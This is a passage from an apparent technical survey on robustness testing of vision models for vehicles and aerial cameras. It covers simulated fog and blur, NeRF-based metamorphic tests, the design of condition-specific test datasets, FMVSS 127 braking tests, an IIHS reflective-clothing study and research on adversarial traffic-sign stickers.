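The scene settings include the camera's altitude, its horizontal distance from the target, the wind speed, the turbulence near the ground, and the brightness of the target and its background. The tester also supplies the image and its scale, meaning the width of ground each pixel covers.

The calculations come from pyBSM, an open-source program. According to pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts*, a camera spreads each point of light into a small blur because of turbulence, vibration, poor focus, the lens opening and the width of the pixels. The program calculates each contribution, combines them into a single blur and applies it to the image. It can also model how many electrons each pixel collects, which determines how visible the sensor's noise is in a dark scene.

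Focal length and distance also determine the level of detail:

width covered by one pixel = pixel spacing × distance / focal length

NRTK's default settings are a sensor pixel spacing of 8 millionths of a metre, a focal length of 4 m and an altitude of 9,000 m, so each pixel covers 1.8 cm of ground directly below the camera. If the target is 12,000 m away along the ground, it is 15,000 m from the camera and each pixel covers 3 cm. A tank 3.19 m wide then spans 106 pixels instead of 177. A tester can repeat this for a series of distances to find where the detector stops detecting tanks. NRTK's *Load Default pyBSM Parameters* takes a photograph of such a tank and renders it at seven horizontal distances from 0 to 4 km.

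In that photograph the tank spans 160 pixels, fewer than the 177 that the default camera would record from directly above. NRTK can't supply the missing detail, because it treats the original image as perfect and can only degrade it. A tester can therefore use it to test whether a cheaper lens would be good enough, but needs images from a better camera to test whether a better lens would help. Before NRTK existed, *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) used a sensor model to judge camera designs by how well a recognition model identified objects in overhead images.

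The simulator also treats every pixel as an equal square of ground and applies the same blur everywhere. This is a reasonable approximation for aerial photographs but a poor one for street scenes, where one car may be 5 m away and another 200 m. It has only two haze settings, with visibilities of 23 km and 5 km, and neither is thick enough to represent fog on a road.

The default values can also mislead. Vibration and electronic noise are zero unless the tester enters something else, and the number of electrons a pixel can hold is set so high that it never affects the result. A tester who changes only the focal length therefore simulates an unusually good sensor. Most of the real values are on the camera's data sheet. For one Sony sensor, pyBSM gives a read noise of 1.0 to 3.7 electrons and a capacity of 51,000 electrons per pixel.

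### A shared interface for natural and adversarial tests

The US defence department funds NRTK as part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which also includes HEART. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, slides from the department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), lists a lack of tools for "operationally-realistic conditions" among the problems its testers face. The slides also list NRTK beside ART, the library HEART is built on.

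The tools connect through MAITE, a set of software rules for five kinds of component: datasets, loaders that deliver the data in batches, augmentations that alter the data, models, and metrics. Any component that follows the rules can replace another of the same kind. NRTK's fog or blur is an augmentation, which takes a batch of images with their labels and returns an altered batch. An adversarial attack also needs access to the model, but both tests can use the same model, images and metric. If a detector then finds 90% of vehicles in clear images, 70% in simulated haze and 5% under attack, the tester knows the differences don't come from a change of dataset or scoring method.

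Testers can also use the same tools to look for the worst natural case. In NRTK's *Testing & Evaluation Guides with MAITE*, the lens-flare example measures both the average and the worst effect on a detector's precision, the share of its detections that are correct.

MAITE's automatic checks show that components fit together, but they do not test whether simulated haze looks like real haze. JATIC covers only the model, and the department has separate guidance for testing whole systems, their human users and their operation in realistic missions. A good result from NRTK and HEART together therefore covers only the first stage of the department's testing process.

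### Simulators, neural radiance fields and generated images

None of the methods described so far can show the back of a car photographed from the front. To create a view from a new position, the tester needs a model of the scene.

A driving simulator builds the scene from three-dimensional models of roads, vehicles and people. Its great advantage is exact ground truth for the position of every object, because the software placed them all. It can also include the feedback that stored images lack. However, a simulated street contains only what its designers thought to include, and it often looks artificial. A model may therefore do badly in a simulator because of the artificial look, or do well there and still fail on a real street.

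Image-generating models can repaint a real photograph to look like night or rain. The results can look convincing, but the model may also change what is in the scene. For example, a model that has learned that rainy streets are usually empty could paint over a pedestrian. A test that still uses the original photograph's labels would then count a miss when the detector correctly reports no pedestrian.

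A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a neural network that learns a single scene from a few hundred photographs taken from different positions. It gives a colour and a density for any point in that scene. To render a new view, the program follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along the ray. A colour counts for less when there is more density in front of it, much as fog hides distant objects.

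Weihl, Wehbe and Wąsowski (2024), in *NeRF-To-Real Tester*, used this method to test vision components for underwater robots and drones. Their tool, N2R-Tester, needs no labels because it uses metamorphic testing, which checks whether a model's outputs for two related images match as expected. For example, if a drone photographs a truck, moves slightly to one side and photographs it again, a classifier should identify the truck the same way in both images.

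The researchers trained ten NeRFs, five of underwater walls and five of vehicles. They rendered each scene from the original camera positions and again after six kinds of movement, such as a small shift combined with a turn, always keeping the object in view. They then tested four image classifiers on the vehicles and four interest point detectors on the walls. An interest point detector picks out distinctive spots, such as corners, that a robot can find again in the next frame to work out how it has moved. The researchers counted a result as inconsistent when the chosen measure of agreement changed by more than a threshold of 10, 20 or 50%.

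The researchers compared real photographs with NeRF images from the same positions. MobileNet, a small network suited to drones, had the lowest agreement in 13 of 15 comparisons. After one of the larger camera movements, it classified a vehicle as a "trash can" with 53% confidence. The researchers also compared the camera movements with three simple alterations from an earlier tool, DeepXplore: a change of brightness, a patch of noise and several black patches. The movements produced a higher median number of inconsistencies on two of the five measures, and on a third at the strictest threshold. The camera movements therefore seem to find some failures that simple alterations miss, but not to be a better test on every measure.

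The cause of an inconsistency is harder to establish. NeRFs produce blurred patches and "ghost walls" where they have too few photographs of an area, and the larger movements took the camera further from where the original photographs were taken. The views most likely to expose a weakness in the model are therefore also the most likely to contain rendering faults. Weihl and colleagues acknowledge these artefacts but leave their effect on the models to later work. Until someone measures that effect, a tester should look at each failed image before attributing the failure to the model.

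Metamorphic testing also misses errors that are consistent across views, such as a classifier labelling a truck as a boat from every angle. Each NeRF covers one scene, so the method is useful for testing a robot that will inspect a particular harbour wall, but NeRFs of ten vehicles provide little evidence about vehicles in general.

### Labels, combined faults and changes over time

According to the fog formula, at about 1.4 times the visibility distance, the difference between pure black and pure white shrinks to less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. When visibility is 20 m, a pedestrian 30 m away is therefore invisible in the image, but her label is still in the file. Whether to count her as a miss depends on the purpose of the test. A comparison of two detectors should leave her out, since neither could have found her, but any claim about the car has to include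 her, because a car that needs 30 m to stop will hit her. A tester can report both figures. Alterations that move or stretch objects are simpler to handle, because the objects' boxes and pixel labels just have to be changed to match.

Faults also tend to occur together. Rain dirties lenses, and dusk leads to long exposures, which cause blur. ImageNet-C adds one main fault at a time, and adding up the separate results doesn't give the effect of a combination. In tests by Hefny and colleagues, the heaviest rain raised the path error of the SLAM program S3PO-GS by 23%, the heaviest dirt on the lens raised it by 33%, and the two together raised it by 243%. But dirt on a cracked lens was hardly worse for ORB-SLAM3 than the crack alone. Nobody can test every combination, so testers have to use the ODD to identify the likely ones.

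The order of the alterations matters too. *R2-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for models that find an object from a description or other reference, applies faults in the order they arise in real life, first at the source, then in the environment, the sensor and transmission. If a program added sensor noise before fog, the fog would hide the noise, which can't happen in a real camera. Even this benchmark combines at most two faults.

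Most altered images are stills, but a camera in use produces a stream of frames. Hendrycks and Dietterich made a second collection, ImageNet-P, of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from one frame to the next. When the picture gradually changed size, the network ResNet-18 gave different answers for neighbouring frames 15.6% of the time. Tests on single images can't reveal this instability, which matters for a car that has to decide whether to brake.

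Altering each frame of a video separately can create a flicker that no real weather produces. Hefny and colleagues avoid this for dirt and cracks by keeping the same pattern throughout the sequence, but they accept some flicker in their artificial night scenes. A fixed pattern doesn't reproduce how real dirt builds up over a journey or how a wiper may remove it in a second.

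## Collecting test images from the conditions of use

To test how a model performs in real fog, a tester has to photograph real fog and decide what share of the test images should show it. That share can determine which of two models scores higher.

Suppose detector A finds 95% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night, while detector B finds 90% by day and 85% at night. If 90% of the pedestrians in the test set appear in daylight, A wins by 91.5% to 89.5%. If half of them appear at night, B wins by 87.5% to 77.5%. The overall score is

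overall score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

where a is the score in each condition and w is that condition's share of the pedestrians. A and B are level when five pedestrians in six appear by day, so A wins only above that share.

A manufacturer whose cars actually meet 90% of their pedestrians by day might choose A. Out of 1,000 pedestrians, A would miss 85 (45 by day and 40 at night), while B would miss 105 (90 by day and 15 at night). But if a miss at night is more than 1.8 times as likely to injure someone as a miss by day, B does less harm. A single percentage can't show this, which is another reason to report results for each condition separately, as Drenkow and colleagues propose. The tester has to plan the image collection so that this is possible.

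### Dividing the operational design domain into conditions

The tester starts by writing down the operational design domain. Waymo's covers geography, road types, speeds, weather, time of day and local traffic law, according to *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019). Standards bodies have published two classifications for automated driving that testers can use for the categories, ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) cites both. Uber's engineers drove manually around the intended area, tagged the footage and broke it down into scenarios. Driving can reveal conditions that nobody anticipated, but only if they occur during the drives.

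*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that the tests have to cover every essential situation in the ODD. The tester therefore divides the ODD into a manageable number of conditions. For example, three kinds of light (day, dusk and night), four kinds of weather (clear, rain, fog and snow) and three kinds of road (city, country and motorway) give 36 combinations.

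Situation coverage is the share of these combinations that a test includes. If the tester has images of 27 of the 36, the coverage is 75%, and the nine missing combinations are the ones to photograph next. A combination counts as covered even if the model fails on every image of it, so coverage does not measure how well the model performs.

*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to faults in a car's camera. It starts from a published list of thirty factors in five groups: differences between cameras, changes with age, wear or dirt from use, the environment, and interactions with the rest of the car. It drops factors that only slow or interrupt the video, because those don't alter the picture. Experts would then give each remaining factor two or three states. For example, a lens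 can have no significant scratches, tolerable scratches, or scratches bad enough to impair detection.

A grid lists the possible combinations of states within each group. The group for use has four factors with two states each and two with three, giving 144 combinations. The published grid has 108, which is the number left if an impact to the vehicle always knocks the sensor out of place. Each row becomes part of a safety requirement. In the paper's example, a car 50 metres from a crossing must correctly locate the pedestrians on or near the crossing under the conditions in a given row.

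Shahbeigi and colleagues use the grids to write requirements rather than to choose tests, but a tester can use the same rows as a checklist for collecting images. The five grids have only 252 rows. Low light is in the environment grid and lens obstructions are in the grid for use, so no row combines them. Including every combination across the five grids would produce about 81 million rows. The paper is a proposal without test results and leaves the choice of the most important combinations to later work.

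A common compromise is to cover every pair of states. In the example, 12 well-chosen combinations out of the 36 include every pairing of light with weather, light with road and weather with road. The test could still miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide, such as fog at night on a country road.

### How many images each condition needs

If one image in 200 is foggy, a random sample of 10,000 images contains about 50 foggy ones, and one mistake changes the score on foggy images by about two percentage points. In *ACDC*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2021) found even fewer foggy images, only 23, among the 10,000 with pixel-level labels in the driving dataset BDD100K.

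Their own dataset, ACDC, contains 1,000 images each of fog, rain and snow, and 1,006 taken at night. A tester can set a similar minimum for every condition, then restore realistic proportions by using the formula above with weights from weather records and traffic counts. The right minimum depends on how low an error rate the manufacturer wants to demonstrate.

Extra images of the same scene add little evidence. At 30 frames a second, a camera takes 300 pictures of a pedestrian who crosses the road in ten seconds, but the pictures show only one encounter, meaning one independent occasion on which the detector has to find someone. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore chose images from each recording that were at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart.

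### Places and cameras absent from training

If the tester splits a collection at random, pictures of the same street can end up in both the training data and the test data. The model may then score well because it was trained on pictures of that street. Sakaridis and colleagues avoided this by splitting the ACDC dataset geographically, so that no location appears in both.

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) used ten datasets to measure how much unfamiliar surroundings affect model performance. One dataset contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing animals. A standard network scored 47.0 on new photographs from the cameras in its training data, but 31.0 on photographs from other cameras. The score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 100 and weights rare and common species equally.

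Another dataset contains 455,954 small images of tissue from five hospitals, and the network classifies each one by whether it contains a tumour. The network was 93.2% accurate on images from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% accurate on images from a hospital outside it, where guessing would give 50%. Koh and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain the tissue.

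Later models have closed much of this gap. Wizwand, a website that collates published results, lists a December 2022 score of 46 on the unseen cameras in *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*. It also lists a July 2024 accuracy of 95.44% on the unseen hospital in *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)*.

A model may score low in a new place because the place is unfamiliar or because its images are harder. Wheat, for example, is harder to count where it grows densely. To separate these effects, Koh and colleagues trained one network on images from some countries and another on a mixture that also included the test countries. In the test countries, the first network scored 49.6% and the second 63.3%, so unfamiliarity lowered the score by about 14 points. They didn't make this comparison for their main hospital result, but the later score of 95.44% makes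 it unlikely that the unseen hospital's images are much harder in themselves.

WILDS can't show how common such losses are, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets in which changing the conditions lowered scores. They left out a driving test based on BDD100K, in which changing the location made no appreciable difference. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Heterogeneous Similarity for Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports no loss of accuracy even on the unseen camera traps, and suggests that training on many locations may have helped. The choice of measure may also matter, since plain accuracy depends mostly on the common species.

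A model's score at one set of new locations may not predict its score at another. *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found only a weak correlation between models' validation and test scores on the camera-trap data, although Koh and colleagues had taken both sets from cameras outside the training data. It also found that certain locations are associated with certain labels, so a model could learn to guess the animal from the background.

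### Choosing the photographs

The way photographs are selected can change a model's score even when they all come from the same source. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) created ImageNetV2, a new test set of 10,000 images for the ImageNet categories. They took the images from the same photo-sharing site as the original set and from a similar period, and used similar instructions. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original test images, and the most accurate model's score fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

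At least ten online workers judged whether each candidate picture showed the named object. For the main test set, Recht and colleagues chose pictures with approval rates that matched those of the original images. When they instead took the ten most widely approved pictures in each category, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original images. Average accuracy on the two new sets therefore differed by about 14 points, although both sets had correct labels.

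Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the drop in accuracy to chance in the workers' votes. If a picture from an unfiltered pool wins seven votes out of ten, and most of the pool is less recognisable, chance has probably raised its score. The original ImageNet pictures had already passed a selection, so one with the same score is likely to be clearer. Matching the two sets by votes therefore let less recognisable pictures into the new set.

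In a simplified model, Engstrom and colleagues treat the new set as a mixture of images like the originals and images like the unfiltered pool. The pool's share is k/(n + k), where n is the number of votes per image and k is larger when the images in the pool are more alike. With k = 4, the share is 29% for ten votes and 9% for forty. When they collected forty new votes per image, average approval was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference left about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. A tester who uses votes to select foggy images should therefore collect a second set of votes to check the selection.

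ObjectNet, which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues released in 2019, also controls how people take the pictures. Photographs on the web usually show a chair upright, in a room and from a convenient angle. For ObjectNet, paid participants photographed objects in their own homes, following instructions on how to turn the object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. Models scored about 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these roughly 50,000 pictures than on ImageNet. The method is easy to adapt to other settings, such as roads for testing a car's vision model. A list of required angles, distances and lighting stops photographers from always choosing the easiest view.

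### Labels in fog and darkness

Fog and darkness can hide objects that annotators need to label. Sakaridis and colleagues therefore drove each route again in clear daylight and used satellite positioning to match every image with a clear view of the same place. Annotators first labelled only what they could identify with certainty in the foggy or dark image, then used the clear image and the original video to fill gaps and correct mistakes. A separate map records which pixels changed in the second step. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image, or about 13,200 hours for the whole dataset.

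The clear image shows where the road is, but not a pedestrian who was there only on the foggy day. The annotators have only the video to identify her. If they miss her, the test counts detecting her as a false alarm and missing her as correct. Pixels that remain unclear after both stages get no label and don't count towards the score, so the test leaves out some of the hardest parts of the image. Another sensor, such as a thermal camera or lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), can help, although thick fog weakens lidar too.

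### Reporting each condition separately

The ACDC results show how much more can be learned when scores are broken down by condition. The table gives scores for the segmentation network HRNet when trained on Cityscapes, which contains images of streets in clear daylight, and when trained on ACDC. Each score measures the overlap between the predicted and correct areas, averaged over 19 categories, with a maximum of 100.

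| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes itself, so testing it only on clear daylight images would have missed most of its problems. These 2021 results don't describe current models, but they show that training on images from the conditions of use can recover most of the lost accuracy, and that night remained the hardest condition even after such training.

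An average over categories can hide failures too. Another network, DeepLabv3+, averaged 59.2 at night after training on night images, but scored only 8.3 on trucks. When there are too many groups for a table, the tester can report the score for the worst one. Koh and colleagues do this for satellite images. In one of their examples, a model correctly classified 55.3% of the images from the Americas but only 32.8% of those from Africa.

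In ACDC, the camera was in front of the windscreen at night and behind it in fog, rain and snow, so a comparison of night with rain includes the effect of the glass. Sakaridis and colleagues kept only footage in which the condition was intense, and recorded one condition at a time. The scores therefore don't measure how well a model performs in light drizzle or on a rainy night.

### Rare events and privacy

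A fleet might drive for years without recording a child running out from behind an overturned lorry in fog. Searching tagged footage, as Uber did, helps testers find rare events already recorded, and they can stage some of the others. Events that nobody has listed are harder to plan for. For example, the list of camera faults that Shahbeigi and colleagues started from omits unusual cases such as reflections that create ghost objects.

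Street photographs also show faces, number plates and homes. Under European Union law, a picture of an identifiable person is personal data, so the collector needs a legal basis for keeping it. Blurring faces makes the pictures easier to share, but it alters the pedestrians a detector must find and makes a face-recognition test impossible. A manufacturer can test on the original pictures in a secure location, then on blurred copies to see whether blurring changes the score. The collector can also photograph volunteers who consent, but they may not resemble the people who use the street.

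### Test images that models have already seen

A model that has trained on the test images can get a high score by memorizing them. Manufacturers can prevent this by collecting their own training data, but many current models learn from huge collections of images from the web, where public test images also circulate. Sakaridis and colleagues withhold the labels for ACDC's 2,000 test images, which stops other researchers from training on the correct answers, but the images themselves could still end up in a training collection.

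*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) raises a related objection to ImageNet-C, the collection of artificially corrupted photographs. LAION, a large public collection of web images, contains pictures with noise, blur, bad weather and compression. A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore show that a model was trained on images with these faults, rather than that it copes well with new ones.

Their alternative, LAION-C, uses six distortions that are unlikely to appear on the web, including replacing parts of the picture with a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with stickers and breaking it into bent vertical lines. The dataset has about 131,000 images in 16 broad categories. One large network recognised 99.8% of undistorted pictures but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the pictures with stickers. After training on the distortions, it recognised 80.6% of the mosaics and 67.4%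 of the pictures with stickers, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information to identify many of the objects.

Li and colleagues also tested 58 models and 19 people. The best models generally matched or beat the best person, although people did better when the vertical lines were strongest. This suggests that the best models can cope with some unfamiliar distortions.

For a safety test, however, having seen fog in training is an advantage. A car buyer wants to know whether the car works in fog, which LAION-C's mosaics and stickers don't test. The photographs underlying LAION-C also come from ImageNet's public validation set, so a model may already have seen them undistorted. A manufacturer can better guard against this by taking new photographs after the model's training has finished and keeping them off the web.

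### Datasets that age

New photographs also go out of date. Recht and colleagues collected pictures from around the same period as ImageNet because cars and mobile phones had changed so much since then. This made their comparison fairer, but a product on sale today has to recognise current cars.

Accuracy can fall substantially when a model is tested on images taken years after its training images. In one WILDS dataset, the training data are satellite images from before 2013, and the test images are from 2016 or later. Accuracy in the worst region was 32.3%, compared with 48.6% when the training data also included images from the test period, a loss that a test set from 2012 would not have revealed.

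Testers therefore need to date their images and regularly add new ones, but keep an older set unchanged so that they can compare successive models. They also need to record which version of a dataset they used. For example, Koh and colleagues report 203,029 photographs in their camera-trap dataset, while *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports 323,847 for a dataset of the same name.

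## Staged tests with real cameras, weather and attacks

In a staged test, the tester chooses the weather, light and traffic, while photographs of real streets show whatever conditions the collector happened to meet. The simplest tests use a camera pointed at a screen in a dark room, and the most elaborate use a car driven at a dummy on a closed track.

### Cameras on a bench

*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek et al., 2024) describes a studio built to vary light and camera settings separately. It is a completely dark room with a large screen, two ceiling lamps and an adjustable camera, all controlled by one computer. The screen shows a picture whose label is known, and the camera photographs it under different lighting and camera settings. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 images.

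The computer varies three camera settings: the ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies the sensor's signal), the shutter speed and the aperture (the width of the lens opening). According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), a paper on adapting cameras to vision models, the test set uses three levels of each setting, or 27 combinations, plus five photographs of each scene in automatic mode. Taking these 32 photographs with the lamps on and again with them off makes 64 per scene, so the 64,000 test images show about 1,000 scenes.

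The slowest shutter speed, a quarter of a second, collects 250 times as much light as the fastest. The highest ISO amplifies the signal 64 times as much as the lowest, and the widest aperture lets in about ten times as much light as the narrowest. The brightest combination is therefore about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest. With a range that wide, some combinations inevitably give pictures that are almost black or almost white. A model's average over all 27 is therefore a poor guide to how it will do with a camera on automatic, and the five automatic photographs are a much better one.

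The 27 combinations help identify which settings suit a model, which may not be the ones that look best to a person. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), by the same team, addresses how to choose them. The studio also has an advantage over a camera simulator such as NRTK, because its photographs include everything the real camera does to a picture, even faults not listed on the camera's data sheet.

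A picture on a screen doesn't move, however, so a slow shutter brightens the photograph without blurring it. On a road, the same setting would blur a passing cyclist. The screen also gives off its own light, so the lamps add glare but barely light the object. A second dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, uses photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting, so the lamps do light the pictures. Its 192,000 test images still show flat pictures, so they test the effects of the camera and the lighting but not of a scene's three-dimensional shape.

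### Fog and rain chambers

Fog obscures objects more the farther they are from the camera, so a fog test needs enough space to place objects at different distances. A fog chamber is a closed hall or tunnel where nozzles fill the air with fine droplets and instruments measure the visibility. The French public agency Cerema runs one in Clermont-Ferrand that can also produce rain.

A tester can photograph dummies at known distances in clear air and then again in fog. If the camera and dummies haven't moved, the labels for the clear picture fit the foggy one exactly. This avoids the main labelling problem of ACDC, where the second drive along a route showed the same road but different people.

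Testers can also use such pairs of photographs to check simulated fog. They add software fog to the clear picture, set to the visibility measured in the chamber, and compare the detector's results in real and simulated fog. If the detector finds a dummy at 25 m in the simulated fog but misses it in the real fog, the simulation is too easy.

The main limit of an indoor chamber is its size. A car at 50 km/h covers 30 m in just over two seconds, so a 30 m chamber suits tests with a stationary camera better than full braking tests. A low roof also keeps large raindrops from reaching their natural speed, because they need to fall several metres first. And the chamber has no sky, so it can't easily reproduce the glare of low sun through mist.

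### A pedestrian braking test under FMVSS 127

Track tests add the rest of the vehicle. The US safety standard FMVSS 127 covers automatic emergency braking, in which a car brakes by itself when a collision is imminent. Under the text in the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, a pedestrian test goes roughly as follows:

1. The tester finds a dry, evenly paved track with a slope of at most 1%. Nothing may hang over the road, and apart from the objects in the test itself, nothing may stand within 7.4 m of either side of the car's path.
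2. The tester waits for a temperature between 0 and 40 °C, wind of no more than 6.7 m/s, and air free of rain, snow, fog and smoke.
3. Daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux, the unit for the light falling on a surface, and the car may not drive towards or away from a low sun. Night tests allow at most 0.2 lux, about as much as a full moon gives. The tester runs them with low beams and separately with high beams.
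4. The tester cleans the sensors, warms the brakes to between 65 and 100 °C, and drives the car for at least a minute so that the braking system can start up.
5. The car approaches an adult or child mannequin. The system has to work at any speed above 10 km/h and below 73 km/h.
6. The car passes if it warns the driver and then brakes without hitting the mannequin.

The adult mannequin imitates a person's appearance and the strength of a person's radar reflection, according to the federal regulatory definition reproduced by CustomsMobile. It can therefore be used to test cars that combine a camera with radar.

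The standard sets narrow tolerances so that runs are comparable. In its test with a stationary dummy car, the tester may pick any speed from 10 to 80 km/h, but must then hold it to within 1.6 km/h and keep the test car within 0.3 m of its planned path. Because the tester chooses the speed, a manufacturer can't tune the system to a single speed.

The pass mark is strict and easy to check, but it doesn't distinguish between slow and fast impacts. A car that slows from 60 to 5 km/h before hitting the mannequin fails, and so does a car that hits it at 60 km/h, with 144 times the energy. An engineer comparing two prototypes would want to record the impact speed as well. The standard also includes a false-alarm test with a steel plate on the road, because a system that braked for everything would pass the pedestrian tests.

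The tests exclude rain and fog, so a pass doesn't show how well the system works in either. The standard does require the system to detect when an obstructed sensor has reduced its performance and to alert the driver. This requirement is useful when mud covers the camera, but meeting it doesn't show how far away the car can recognise a person in drizzle.

### Why FMVSS 127 is not yet in force

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, adopted the standard in May 2024 with *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). Carmakers asked it to reconsider. That November, in an amendment of the same name in the Federal Register (2024), NHTSA corrected an error in the hidden-pedestrian scenario and clarified some details but rejected their other requests. The industry's trade group went to court in January 2025, and the case was still on hold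 in spring 2026, according to the National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

Large manufacturers have to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate from 1 September 2029. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving that date to 1 September 2031 (*Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Despite the title, the 2029 date stands until NHTSA issues a final rule. The public has 60 days to comment after the proposal is published in the Federal Register.

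NHTSA based the delay on preliminary tests in which cars from the 2025 model year had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. According to the notice quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency is concerned that some cars would fail the standard and that manufacturers could not then sell them. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes a statement from the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety that called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

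### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, found a failure on the track without an attacker or bad weather. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from the 2023 model year at night: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three used cameras, and two also had radar.

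Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin that was moving across a crosswalk, starting from either the near or the far side of the road. The researchers lit the crosswalk at 0, 10 or 20 lux and dressed the mannequin in one of four ways:

- black clothing;
- white clothing;
- black clothing under a reflective running jacket;
- black clothing with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, an arrangement that helps human drivers recognise a moving person.

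This gave 24 combinations with low beams. Two more tests used high beams and black clothing. The researchers ran each combination up to three times, but stopped early if the car clearly wasn't responding, or if it cut its speed by at least 37 km/h twice in a row.

The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of the 167 trials. The Honda hit it in 84% of its 55 trials, the Mazda in 88% of 59, and the Subaru in 2% of 53 (one collision). These rates combine all the clothing and lighting conditions tested, so they don't measure the effect of reflective material. They also depend on the mix of conditions the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often the cars would hit real pedestrians.

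The effect of the clothing is clearer in the Mazda's average reduction in speed with low beams:

| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jacket helped the Mazda on dark and dimly lit roads but not under the brightest lighting. The strips stopped it from braking at all. The Honda did not slow down in any trial with the jacket or the strips. It also failed to slow for black clothing on an unlit road with low beams, so the evidence against reflective clothing comes from the lit crosswalk, where the Honda braked for black and white clothes. The Subaru's only collision involved the strips at 10 lux.

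Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have detected the strips as separate pieces rather than as a person. The experiment can't confirm this, because it recorded the cars' behavior but not their detectors' output. The fault could lie in the vision model, in how the car combines camera and radar data, or in the rule for when to brake. A bench test of the detector alone, using photographs of the same mannequin, could help separate these possibilities.

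In the IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the institute's president, David Harkey, called it "untenable" that safety clothing may make people harder for these systems to recognise. But road workers' clothing usually has the reflective strips on bright fluorescent material, a combination Kidd and Spivey didn't test. They also tested only three cars at one speed, so their results can't show how common the problem is.

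Because the test was staged, the researchers knew where the mannequin was in every run, so a miss could not go unnoticed as it might on a public road. They could also change only the clothes, which makes traffic, location and the pedestrian's behaviour unlikely explanations for the difference.

The study also shows how staging tends to leave out variety. Testing organisations around the world use mannequins built to set requirements, and Kidd and Spivey warn that this may encourage manufacturers to design systems narrowly around them. A system can become very good at recognising the standard mannequin in its standard clothes. More variety would help, but it multiplies the work. Adding a child mannequin, a second speed and a wet road would have increased the researchers' 24 combinations to 192 for each car.

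Even then, a staged test, like a simulated street, contains only what somebody thought to include. The researchers put the strips on the mannequin because they already suspected that strips might matter. A tester would add a pedestrian carrying a mattress only after imagining the case or learning that a car had failed to recognise one.

### Altered traffic signs

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues showed that stickers on a real road sign could make a research model misread it. This mattered because an attacker can put stickers on a sign without access to the camera's output, which an attack on an image file requires. The stickers also had to work from several distances and angles, whereas a change designed for one image usually fails when the view changes.

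*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign-recognition system in real driving conditions. Success on one car shows that such attacks are possible, but not that they work on cars in general.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four commercial vehicle models, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33.2% of the commercial sign-recognition systems sold there in 2023. They used attacks designed on publicly available vision models to try to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs from the cars. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, and an attacker probably wouldn't either.

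The attacks had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack, research model and car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two combinations that worked must have worked every time, since 2 out of 30 is 6.67%.

Poor reproduction of the attacks doesn't explain the difference. Before testing the cars, Wang and colleagues repeated three of the attacks on the research models used in the original papers. Their success rates were 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7%, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%.

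One likely factor is that today's commercial systems commonly store a detected sign and its position until the car has passed it, as Wang and colleagues found. An attack that hides a sign from such a system therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, whereas an attack that makes the car detect a false sign has to succeed only once.

A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. If an attack succeeds with probability p at each of n independent moments, then

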